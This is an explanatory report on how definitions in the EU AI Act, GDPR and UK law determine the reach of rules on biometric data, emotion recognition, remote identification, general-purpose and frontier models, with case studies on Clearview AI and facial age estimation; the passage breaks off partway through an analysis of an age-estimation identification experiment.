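# How legal definitions decide what AI rules cover: biometric data, emotion recognition, general-purpose AI and frontier models

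## How a definition sets the reach of an AI rule

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually open with a list of defined terms, and those definitions determine who has to comply. A rule on "emotion recognition systems" binds only people who make or use systems that meet the law's definition of that term. A rule's scope is the set of systems, data, uses or companies it applies to. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and several US states, companies and regulators disagree about the scope of rules on biometric data, emotion recognition, general-purpose AI and the most powerful "frontier" models. They disagree partly because AI products are easy to alter. A developer can sometimes avoid an obligation by changing the data a product uses or what its marketing promises, even if the product still does much the same job.

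### One call-centre tool, several outcomes

A hypothetical call-centre tool listens to callers and gives each one a mood score, so that a supervisor can step in when someone is getting angry. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) includes keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible among those duties. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses.

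Those duties apply only if the tool meets three conditions. It must be an "AI system", which means roughly a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or other outputs. A script that counted how often callers said "refund" would probably not qualify. The tool must also identify or infer emotions or intentions, and it must do so from biometric data, a condition that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) stresses in its reading of the definition. The invented product infers mood from the sound of a voice, so it meets all three conditions and is an emotion recognition system.

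Now suppose the vendor has the tool read a live transcript instead of the audio. The supervisor still sees a mood score for the caller, but the tool no longer works from biometric data, so the duties for emotion recognition systems no longer apply. CMS, another law firm, lists inferring emotions from written text among the Commission's examples of what the Act's emotion recognition ban does not cover. Other duties might apply if the supervisor used the scores to rate staff, because the tool could then be high-risk under a separate heading for managing workers.

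Analysing employees' voices instead of callers' has a much larger effect. A tool that infers call-centre employees' anger from their voices is illegal in the EU, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses. The German regulator's list of examples, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, includes a nearly identical product. Here too, the ban applies only if a use meets every condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds that this is true of all the Act's prohibitions, so each one covers only very specific uses.

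A redesign here means a change to a product, its inputs, its stated purpose or a company's structure that moves the product or company outside a definition, whether or not that was the intent. For example, a vendor might switch from recordings to transcripts because text is cheaper to store, without considering the AI Act.

### Four kinds of test

The transcript version falls outside the rule because the definition uses an input test, which means it depends on the kind of data a system works from. Input tests are fairly easy to apply, since an engineer can check what goes into the system. Their weakness is that they can cover one system and exclude another that produces the same output.

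Most of the high-risk category depends on a purpose test, a test based on what the data or system is for. A system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) has in mind, as shown by the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This seems to let providers choose their own classification, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tries to prevent the most blatant ways of doing so. Under the draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A provider that presents a system as good for nearly anything, without consistent limits, will also count as intending the high-risk uses. A customer who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's obligations.

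Data protection law also has a purpose test, under which biometric data gets extra protection when someone uses it to identify a person. Identification usually relies on a biometric template, a numerical representation of a face, voice or other trait that a computer can compare with others to recognise whose it is.

A capability test depends on what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models applies this kind of test, covering models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Many researchers prefer the term "foundation model", meaning a model that is built with large amounts of data and computation and can be used in many different applications.

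Finally, a size test depends on a number, such as a company's revenue or the computation used to train a model, which is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps). For example, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Legislators often combine these tests. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, prohibits providers from marketing a system *intended* to generate such material, or one that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A test based only on purpose would not have covered an image generator that had no filters but whose provider described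 a harmless purpose.

A definition leaves a gap when it misses something that poses the risk the rule is aimed at, and it overreaches when it covers something that doesn't. People who agree on every fact about a product can still disagree about which error, if any, a definition makes, because they disagree about what the risk is. Excluding the transcript tool leaves a gap if the danger of mood scoring is that companies act on guesses about how people feel. The exclusion is correct if the danger is that machines read involuntary signals from people's bodies, because the tool is then milder.

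Business groups mostly complain that definitions cover too much. When the consultation on the draft high-risk guidelines closed in July 2026, they warned that the text could cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI, according to Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. The EU's legislators had just accepted a similar complaint about the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. They concluded that the old definition was unclear and risked covering more systems than the danger justified. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only assists the user or improves performance does not count. The drawback is that more now depends on how the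 provider describes its product.

### Why legislators draw sharp lines

Statutes often use cut-offs, although risk seldom changes sharply at a single point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem directly. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models. The report describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity receives more scrutiny.

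The report concedes that thresholds are imperfect. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold is a sharp cutoff, and legislators have to base it on something they can count even when they can't count the risk itself. For example, US consumer law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, though a toy with 99 parts per million poses nearly the same risk as one with 101.

Thresholds can still be worth having because they spare organisations whose compliance costs would be out of proportion to the risk, and they let regulators concentrate on fewer targets. For example, US employers with ten or fewer workers are exempt from keeping some injury records, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely. Thresholds also help providers tell whether a rule applies to them, which is the reason EU legislators gave for rewriting the definition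 of "safety component". The alternative is an open standard, such as the "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in the new ban on intimate imagery. This is harder to design around, but a company may learn only from a regulator or a judge whether its product met the standard.

What should the number measure? Bommasani and colleagues see four candidates:

- the developer, for instance by head count
- the cost of building the model, for instance in computation
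- the model itself, for instance by how well it finds software vulnerabilities
- its impact, for instance by number of users

Most of these are size tests, though a score on a vulnerability benchmark is better seen as a numerical test of capability. By default, the report advises measuring whatever the policy is about. Company size is a sensible measure for a law meant to shield start-ups, and a model's dangerous abilities are a sensible measure for one meant to prevent misuse.

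That advice is hard to follow in practice. A developer learns how many people use a model only after release, which is too late to impose duties on how it handles training data. Experts have not settled which risk evaluations to trust. Some quantities are visible only to the developer, so the company decides for itself whether the law applies. Bommasani and colleagues, citing experience in New York, warn that such a law may achieve little. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but it is a worse measure of danger, so legislators tend to have to choose between measuring risk well and setting a threshold they can apply.

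A badly chosen measure can both exclude companies a rule should cover and include ones it shouldn't. A general threshold based on company size could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models became very influential, yet cover big firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Partly for this reason, the report urges legislators to include a way to update the threshold and to replace the measure when it stops working.

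### The laws, and what applies now

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs the handling of personal data in the EU whether or not AI is involved. It gives stricter protection to "special category" data, such as health data and biometric data used to identify someone. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, publishes guidance on it.

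The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The highest category contains nine prohibited practices, and the next contains high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition. Some systems carry only transparency duties: a chatbot should tell people that they are not talking to a human, and deep fakes need labels. The Act places no requirements on other systems, which were estimated to be 85% of all AI systems when the Commission was preparing its proposal (European Commission, 2025). General-purpose models have a separate chapter, which the Council and Parliament added during negotiations. Many of the Act's duties apply to providers,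 and others apply to deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally.

The American rules come from states and one city. Illinois has regulated how private entities collect biometric identifiers since 2008, California and New York have laws on frontier models, and New York City has one on automated hiring tools. Each law defines its own terms.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable. According to the text in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, Parliament approved its position on 16 June 2026, the Council gave its decision on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated by its research service in October 2026, wrongly gives 29 May 2026 as the date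 of adoption. The AI Act's timetable is now as follows.

| From | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose model duties; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition (intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material); marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
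| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

As of early December 2026, the high-risk regime is the main part of the law that does not yet apply. The hypothetical mood-scoring tool would not yet be subject to any high-risk duties, while the version that monitors staff has been illegal since February 2025. The legislators attribute the delay largely to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards.

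Companies can plan around the start date. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before the start date, later units of the same type and model get the same treatment. A vendor who launched the mood-scoring tool in November 2027 and then left its design unchanged could keep selling it to private call centres without the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

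### Who decides what a definition means

Providers are usually the first to apply an AI Act definition, when they classify their own systems under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission issues guidelines to help both. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Skadden still expects the guidelines to influence how regulators read the Act and what they enforce. That seems right, at least until the Court rules on the terms in question.

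Those high-risk guidelines still appear to be a draft. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, a month longer than first planned. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but as of early December there were no reports that it had done so. A company classifying a product today is therefore working from a non-binding text that may still change.

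British courts interpret the UK GDPR. In the United States, each state's highest court has final authority over the meaning of that state's statutes, so a federal judge applying an Illinois law must follow the Illinois Supreme Court's interpretation of its terms.

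## When a face image becomes biometric data in EU and UK law

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself on a public web page. A company's software copies the picture, finds her face and computes a biometric template. A police officer later uploads a still from a security camera, and the software searches its database for the closest match. The photograph is personal data from the start because it shows an identifiable person. It becomes biometric data only at a later step, which can come sooner under the AI Act than under the GDPR.

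### From photograph to template

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification. The UK GDPR has the same wording. A holiday photograph doesn't meet this definition when someone posts it online, even if her friends would recognise her at once, because nobody has yet put it through that kind of processing. Under Recital 51, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the GDPR, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication.

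Finding the face in the picture probably doesn't create biometric data. A camera app that draws a box around each face to set the focus has processed the image, but the position of a box can't tell one person from another. Because a template can, the company holds biometric data about the woman under the GDPR from the moment its software computes the template.

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special category data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Biometric data falls into this category only when it is processed for the purpose of "uniquely identifying a natural person". The GDPR therefore applies a capability test (whether the data could single someone out) and then a purpose test (whether it is processed to do so). A laboratory that computed templates only to study how faces age would meet the first test but arguably not the second. Vendors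 of facial age estimation make a similar argument about their products.

The company in the example makes templates so that the police can find out who people are, so Article 9 applies to the woman's template even if no search ever returns it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes the same approach in its February 2024 guidance on biometric recognition, a term it uses for both identification and verification. It treats both as involving special category data. In the ICO's view, a template counts as special category data however briefly it exists. This matters most for live facial recognition, where cameras scan a crowd and the software almost immediately deletes the templates of everyone who isn't on a watchlist. Article 9 still applies to such a system, although fast deletion may reduce the harm.

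English judges had reached a similar result in 2019, in a case that Cardiff resident Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police over its use of such cameras. The force argued that its software uniquely identified only the people on its watchlist. The High Court disagreed, because the software had to distinguish each passer-by from everyone else before it could rule that person out. A year later, the Court of Appeal found the force's use of the cameras unlawful on other grounds.

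The classification has practical consequences. On the day it published the guidance, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The ICO objected that Serco had not shown why it needed the scans when ID cards or fobs could be used instead.

### Two definitions of one term

Article 3(34) of the AI Act repeats the GDPR definition almost word for word, including the examples of facial images and fingerprints, but omits the requirement that the data allow or confirm unique identification. Suppose software measures the angle of a woman's mouth and eyebrows, labels her "cheerful" and keeps nothing that could distinguish her from other people. Those measurements probably aren't biometric data under the GDPR, but they may well be under the AI Act, because its definition depends more on whether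 the data comes from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics than on whether it could identify them.

According to the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the omission is deliberate because the Act also regulates systems that sort people into categories or infer their emotions, which may not need to identify anyone. The Commission had already taken this view in its guidelines on prohibited practices, where it concluded that each definition applies within its own law.

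The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objects that the Commission seems to have disregarded Recital 14 of the AI Act, under which biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's concept. The think tank thinks the recital appears to give the GDPR definition precedence. It doesn't explicitly say that the Act should be read as including the identification clause, but it wants the conflict resolved because proving that data allows unique identification is hard. It also acknowledges that, under the narrow reading, the workplace ban would no longer cover most emotion recognition systems.

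The broad reading seems stronger. Recital 14 also states that biometric data can be used for identification, categorising people and recognising emotions, and the Commission's newer draft cites the recital to support its position. The EU's Court of Justice has also held repeatedly that a recital can't override the wording of an article. The best argument for the narrow reading is consistency, since under the broad reading a company has to give one term two meanings when it classifies the same data. A court could also take a middle course by using the GDPR to interpret the words that the two definitions share, such as "specific technical processing", without restoring the missing clause.

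### Remote identification and verification

Under the AI Act, only some systems that use biometric data are high-risk. Annex III lists three biometric uses, and the one that concerns recognising people is "remote biometric identification". This covers systems intended to identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It excludes verification, which confirms that a person is who they claim to be. According to Recital 17, verification is excluded because it is likely to have a minor impact on people's rights, whereas a remote system may process the faces of a large number of people without their active involvement.

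The GDPR doesn't distinguish between verification and identification in this way. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, treats both as processing of special category data. A customer who logs in to her bank with her face is therefore giving it data protected by Article 9 of the GDPR, even though the AI Act doesn't class the login system as high-risk.

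The European Commission's draft guidelines contain dozens of examples, and several come in near-identical pairs.

| Setting | Outside the remote identification class | Inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Border gate | Compares a traveller's face with the image in their passport chip | Also checks the face against a criminal database |
| Metro station | Ticket barrier with a sensor that passengers approach | Surveillance cameras on walls and ceilings |
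| Stadium | Camera at the entrance that banned fans have to step in front of | Search of ceiling-camera images after an incident |
| Police database search | Mugshot of a suspect in custody | Fingerprint found at a crime scene |
| Following a suspect | By clothing colour and body outline | By comparing their gait with a stored profile |

As the mugshot example shows, a person can be actively involved without consenting. A suspect in custody can hardly refuse the photograph, but under the draft the suspect still counts as taking part. Active involvement requires people to present themselves knowingly to the sensor, so telling them that cameras are present is not enough.

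Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile with the reason for the rule. In one, the police check everyone who enters a fenced-off city square during a public event against a watchlist of terrorism suspects. The draft excludes this from the class because notices warn visitors in advance and each visitor has to stand in a marked zone and face the scanner. In another, a "smart corridor" films people from several angles as they walk into a concert without stopping, and compares them with a database of people who have registered. The draft's reasoning is that registered visitors are actively participating. But the system can only detect unregistered visitors by scanning them too, and they have not signed up. The High Court relied on much the same point in the Bridges case.

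These examples suggest that an organiser who wanted to check a crowd against a watchlist could avoid high-risk classification by moving the cameras from the ceiling to the gate, putting up notices and painting a box on the floor. The system could still search the same database for the same people. This is only a possibility so far, since the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. The distinction also has some merit, because people at a gate at least know about the scan and can turn back.

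Tracking by clothing is a clearer gap if the risk is that the police can follow someone across a city, because a red coat works as well as a face while the person is wearing it. If the risk is instead that people can never escape a record of their own bodies, the exclusion makes sense, because people can change their clothes.

### Live and later searches

The AI Act also distinguishes remote identification systems by speed. In a "real-time" system, capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so that nobody can avoid it by adding a delay of a few seconds. The Act calls slower systems "post-remote".

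Whether identification happens in real time matters most for police use. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned law enforcement from using real-time remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces, except to find certain victims and missing persons, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The Act classes later searches of recorded footage as high-risk but allows them. It treats real-time systems that shops or stadiums run for their own purposes the same way, although the GDPR may still prohibit them.

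Article 26(10) will also require approval for some later searches, when police conduct a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. The approval must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. The European Commission gives the example of investigators who take a kidnapper's face from a witness's video and look for it in recordings from other cameras along the escape route. Officers don't need approval for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence, so they can run an image of that person against a database to find out who it is.

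The search in the opening example is probably of this exempt kind. It is remote, because the woman takes no part in it, and it uses a recorded image. The system would therefore be high-risk, but the officer would need no special approval. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is very similar. It compares a picture from the internet or a security camera with pictures that someone has collected from the internet and indexed.

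### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, uses crawlers to search the public internet for human faces and copy the images, according to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Software then computes a set of numbers for each face, which Clearview calls facial vectors, and stores it in a searchable database. A client uploads a picture and gets back similar faces, with links to where they appeared online. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, puts the collection at more than 60 billion images.

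European regulators had little difficulty applying the definition to Clearview. The photographs alone might not have been biometric data, but Clearview had used technical processing on them to tell people apart. The Dutch authority described the result as a unique biometric code for each face and compared it to a fingerprint. Hamburg's regulator distinguished most sharply between the photographs and the data derived from them. In a case that one man brought about his own pictures, it announced in January 2021 that Clearview would have to delete the mathematical value derived from his face, but it did not demand deletion of the photographs. France's authority relied mainly on the more basic rule that any processing of personal data needs a legal basis. Clearview had none, whether or not the values it derived from faces were special category data.

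Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France imposed a further €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with the original order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. As far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid none of these fines. It maintains that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, hoping that personal liability would be more effective than fines. The AI Act now bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, but a regulator would have the same difficulty collecting a fine for breaking that ban.

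In the UK, the argument has been about jurisdiction. The ICO fined Clearview just over £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview appealed. According to Biometric Update's *Narrow UK biometric data privacy win for Clearview*, the company had responded to criticism by pledging to sell only to government agencies that work on criminal law enforcement and national security. In October 2023 the lower court, the First-tier Tribunal, ruled that Clearview's work for foreign agencies of this kind fell outside the law's material scope, meaning the kinds of activity it covers. Changing its customers had thus put Clearview outside the ICO's jurisdiction without any change to its software, although the company may not have made the change with UK law in mind.

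On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal allowed most of the ICO's appeal. It held that the exemption protects activities reserved to states, and that a private company doesn't gain the exemption by selling to states. It also found that the lower tribunal had too little evidence to conclude that all of Clearview's clients did police or security work.

The Upper Tribunal then considered whether Clearview was "monitoring" the behaviour of people in the UK, which would bring it under the UK GDPR even though it is a foreign company with no UK office. Clearview says it only runs a search engine for faces. The judges compared its system to CCTV, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, whether or not anyone watches the footage. According to Ashfords, they also relied on how much the pictures reveal about behaviour, since they might show someone drinking, smoking or attending a match.

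That is still the latest ruling. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026, but no judgment had appeared by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues:

- whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour
- whether its processing "relates to" monitoring by its clients
- whether it escapes the law because those clients are foreign states

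The campaign group Privacy International, which supports the ICO in the case, argues that the appeal must fail if Clearview loses on the first issue. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview says a deletion order could end its business. This is presumably because the company can't easily tell which of its billions of face images show UK residents. An ICO victory wouldn't settle the fine, because the Upper Tribunal sent that question back to the lower court, according to the law firm RPC in *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

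### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would change the GDPR and other laws. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already amended the AI Act. Two of the proposed changes would affect biometrics.

Under one proposed change to the definition of personal data, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if someone else could do so. The Commission presented this as a clarification of recent case law from the Court of Justice. Supporters say it would spare companies from applying the whole GDPR to coded records they can't trace to anyone.

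Biometric data has to be personal data first, so the change could have had a large effect on face analysis. A company that held unlabelled face measurements might have argued that it couldn't identify anybody, so the GDPR didn't apply. The same argument might have worked under the AI Act, which borrows the GDPR's definition of personal data. This case is hypothetical, and a regulator could reply that the purpose of a face template is to pick someone out. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

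The other change would add an exception to Article 9 for verification. *Changes to GDPR Article 9* (Tsuiman, 2025), a letter from the identity-checking company Veriff to Estonia's justice ministry, quotes the proposed text. The processing would have to be necessary to confirm someone's identity, and either the biometric data or the means needed for the check would have to be under that person's "sole control". A template that never leaves the customer's phone would qualify. A bank that kept templates on its own servers probably wouldn't, unless only the customer held the key to decrypt them.

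Data protection authorities like this idea much better. They welcomed the exception on condition that the individual really does keep control, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. They also asked for wording that makes clear that organisations should use less intrusive checks where reasonable, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm.

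Industry mostly objects that the exception is too narrow. Cairney and Jouannin, in *Digital Omnibus*, a presentation for the airline association IATA, argue that passengers would have to verify themselves again at check-in, security and boarding. They prefer a "one-to-some" model, in which an airport compares each face with those of passengers who have opted in. Eurosmart (2026), which represents the digital security industry, wants the exception to cover identification as well, provided that no single organisation can read the stored biometric data. This condition addresses the main danger of a central database, that a thief or future owner could use it to recognise everyone in it. The airlines' proposal depends more on passengers' consent and on safeguards that it does not specify.

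EU member states, meeting as the Council, agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They rejected the new definition of personal data and kept the verification exception with added safeguards. An earlier Council draft allowed such checks only where necessary and proportionate, as Agence Europe reported in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The digital rights network EDRi had welcomed the Council's retreat from the new definition in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) instead argues that the Council has given up too much. It objects that the Council's approach moves substance from the articles into the recitals, leaving more to the regulators whose strict readings, in its view, made reform necessary.

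The European Parliament must agree its position before the two institutions can negotiate a final text. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The Parliament did not appear to have agreed a position by early December 2026, and the GDPR's rules on biometric data remain unchanged.

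## Facial age estimation: biometric or not?

A website that has to keep children out can ask each visitor for a selfie and have software estimate their age. The visitor doesn't need to give a name or show a document, and the operator can delete the picture at once. The British company Yoti had carried out more than 850 million such checks by July 2025, according to its *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025). The GDPR's two tests for biometric data can give different answers about these checks, because one depends on what the data could be used for and the other on what the company does use it for.

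### From selfie to age

The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2022) describes how Yoti's product works. The software finds the face in the picture and passes only that part to a neural network, as a grid of pixels represented by numbers. The network puts these numbers through layers of simple calculations, each feeding its results to the next, and produces a single number, the estimated age. The whole process takes between 1 and 1.5 seconds. Yoti trained the network on many faces of people whose ages it knew, keeping the adjustments that brought the estimates closer to the true ages. It did not program the network to look for wrinkles or grey hair.

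Each layer between the picture and the age produces a vector, a list of numbers that describes the face in some way. The software discards these vectors within milliseconds. Face recognition software also turns a face into a vector, but it uses it as a template to compare with others. An age estimator makes no such comparison, so its purpose is clearly not to identify anyone, and Article 9 of the GDPR shouldn't apply. Its vectors might still contain enough information to tell people apart, in which case they could be biometric data under Article 4(14).

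### What British and EU regulators decided

In 2021, Yoti and the ICO disagreed about whether facial age estimation uses biometric data. Responding to an ICO opinion, Yoti insisted that its technology "does not create or use biometric facial geometry", according to Biometric Update's *Yoti says no biometric data in age estimation tech*. The question arose while Yoti was in the ICO's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the regulator advises companies on new products. Yoti had joined to extend its software to children aged 6 to 12.

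In April 2022 the ICO concluded that the tool doesn't process special category data, because it sorts people by age without identifying them. The ICO assumed, without deciding, that the tool processes biometric data. It explained that whether the tool does so would make little practical difference to Yoti, since the demanding extra duties come from Article 9. That seems right, because an age estimator can stay outside Article 9 even if its vectors could identify people.

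The case led the ICO to rewrite its guidance. It had told organisations to comply with Article 9 whenever they used biometrics to learn something about a person or treat them differently. It now says such uses are only "likely" to count as identification. A company that thinks its product is an exception has to document its reasons and evidence in a risk assessment. The ICO relied on Yoti's account of how the software works, so its conclusion may not hold for a competitor's product that works differently.

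The EDPB had already made a similar exception in its Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices, finalised in January 2020. In one example, a shop uses a camera to choose advertisements according to customers' age and gender. Article 9 doesn't apply if the system only classifies people, but it applies from the start, even with the same camera, if the shop stores templates so that it can recognise returning customers and keep showing them tailored advertisements.

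The engineer Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, calls this exception the main legal basis for age estimation in Europe, but sees a conflict with the EDPB's later guidelines on police use of facial recognition. The conflict looks slight, because those guidelines cover verification and identification, and an age estimator does neither. They also refer readers to the 2019 guidelines for further guidance, and the EDPB published a plain-language summary of the 2019 guidelines as recently as April 2026.

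### Cameras in French tobacco shops

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, assessed age-estimation cameras in July 2025 without relying on either test. Some tobacconists had installed the cameras, which showed a green or red light depending on the customer's estimated age. According to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025), the designers presented the system as compliant because it didn't store, record or transmit the images. The CNIL decided that the cameras were neither necessary nor proportionate.

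The CNIL's main argument was that the cameras can only estimate age. Tobacconists must still ask customers for proof of age (CNIL, *Rapport annuel 2025*, 2026), so the cameras add surveillance without replacing the existing check. The cameras also scanned everyone who came in, which left customers no real way to exercise their right to object. And the CNIL feared that widespread use would make people accept constant monitoring as normal.

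None of these objections depends on whether the data is biometric, because necessity and proportionality apply to all personal data. Some readers still thought the decision classified the data. Lewis Silkin's commentary describes it as biometric. According to Biometric Update's *Age estimation at the shop, age verification online*, the anti-smoking group Génération sans tabac warned that the CNIL classes facial age estimation as sensitive data processing. Biometric Update thinks the group misunderstood the technology.

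The result might differ for a selfie that someone chooses to take for one transaction. Marshalkin notes that the CNIL's 2022 guidance permits facial age estimation online if the user consents and the processing happens locally.

### Can an age estimator recognise people?

The ICO acknowledges in its 2024 guidance that data may be biometric if it makes identification possible, even when the company doesn't intend to identify anyone. Marshalkin's May 2026 paper tries to measure whether age estimators make identification possible. The paper discloses that Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which sells age estimators, and that two of the tested models are Sumsub's own.

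The experiment covered 14 models. Seven estimate age, and some of these also estimate gender or race. Three others detect sex, emotion or an attempt to fool the camera, and three are general image models. The last, ArcFace, is a face recognition model that serves as a benchmark for identification ability. Marshalkin gave each model pairs of photographs, extracted the vectors from its intermediate layers and measured how similar the two vectors in each pair were. A pair counted as a match if the similarity was above a chosen cut-off.

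Such a test can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it wrongly rejects. A stricter cut-off lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a false non-match rate means little without the false match rate at the same cut-off. Marshalkin mostly set the false match rate at 1%.

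The pairs came from three standard benchmarks. Labeled Faces in the Wild, the easiest, contains 6,000 pairs of ordinary photographs of public figures. AgeDB-30 pairs pictures taken up to 30 years apart, and CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile. The table shows the miss rates for some of the models. Where there are two figures, the second comes from another experiment, in which Marshalkin trained an addition to the model to recognise people.

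| Model | Ordinary photos | 30-year gap | Front and profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 0.23% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Sumsub age estimator | 27% → 2% | 97% → 67% | 80% → 28% |
| FairFace (age, gender, race) | 57% → 20% | 98% → 97% | 82% → 74% |
| SSR-Net (age) | 95% → 81% | 98% → 98% | 97% → 96% |
| ImageNet classifier (everyday objects) | 76% → 9% | 98% → 88% | 96% → 56% |

Before the extra training, the age estimators missed between 27% and 95% of the true pairs on the easiest benchmark, while ArcFace missed 0.23%. Marshalkin concludes that age estimators can't identify individuals and that all of them perform "at or near chance", but the claim about chance is too strong. At a 1% false match rate, pure guessing would miss 99% of the true pairs. SSR-Net did little better than that, but Sumsub's estimator missed 27%. All seven age estimators were close to guessing only on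 the pairs with a 30-year gap.

Even so, finding 73% of true pairs is far from enough to identify a stranger. With a 1% false match rate, a search through a million faces would return about 10,000 wrong people. In a shop with 100 regular customers, the same software would return about one wrong person and usually the right one too. Marshalkin disregards such small groups because the ICO asks whether the data identifies someone directly and accurately, without other information.

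Official standards for checking identity are much stricter than the main test. US federal guidelines allow a false match rate of at most 0.01% and recommend missing fewer than 5% of true pairs. At that false match rate, Sumsub's estimator missed 64% of true pairs on the easiest benchmark, about 13 times the recommended limit. This figure is less reliable because the benchmark has only 3,000 pairs of different people, and 0.01% of those is less than one pair. The paper says age estimators fall "two orders of magnitude" short of regulatory requirements, but the hundredfold gap is between Sumsub's estimator and ArcFace.

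### What the extra training reveals

Comparing vectors directly might miss information that is present but hard to extract. To check, Marshalkin kept each model unchanged, attached a small network to its last layer and trained only that network on face images labelled by identity. This reduced the miss rate of Sumsub's estimator on ordinary photographs from 27% to 2%.

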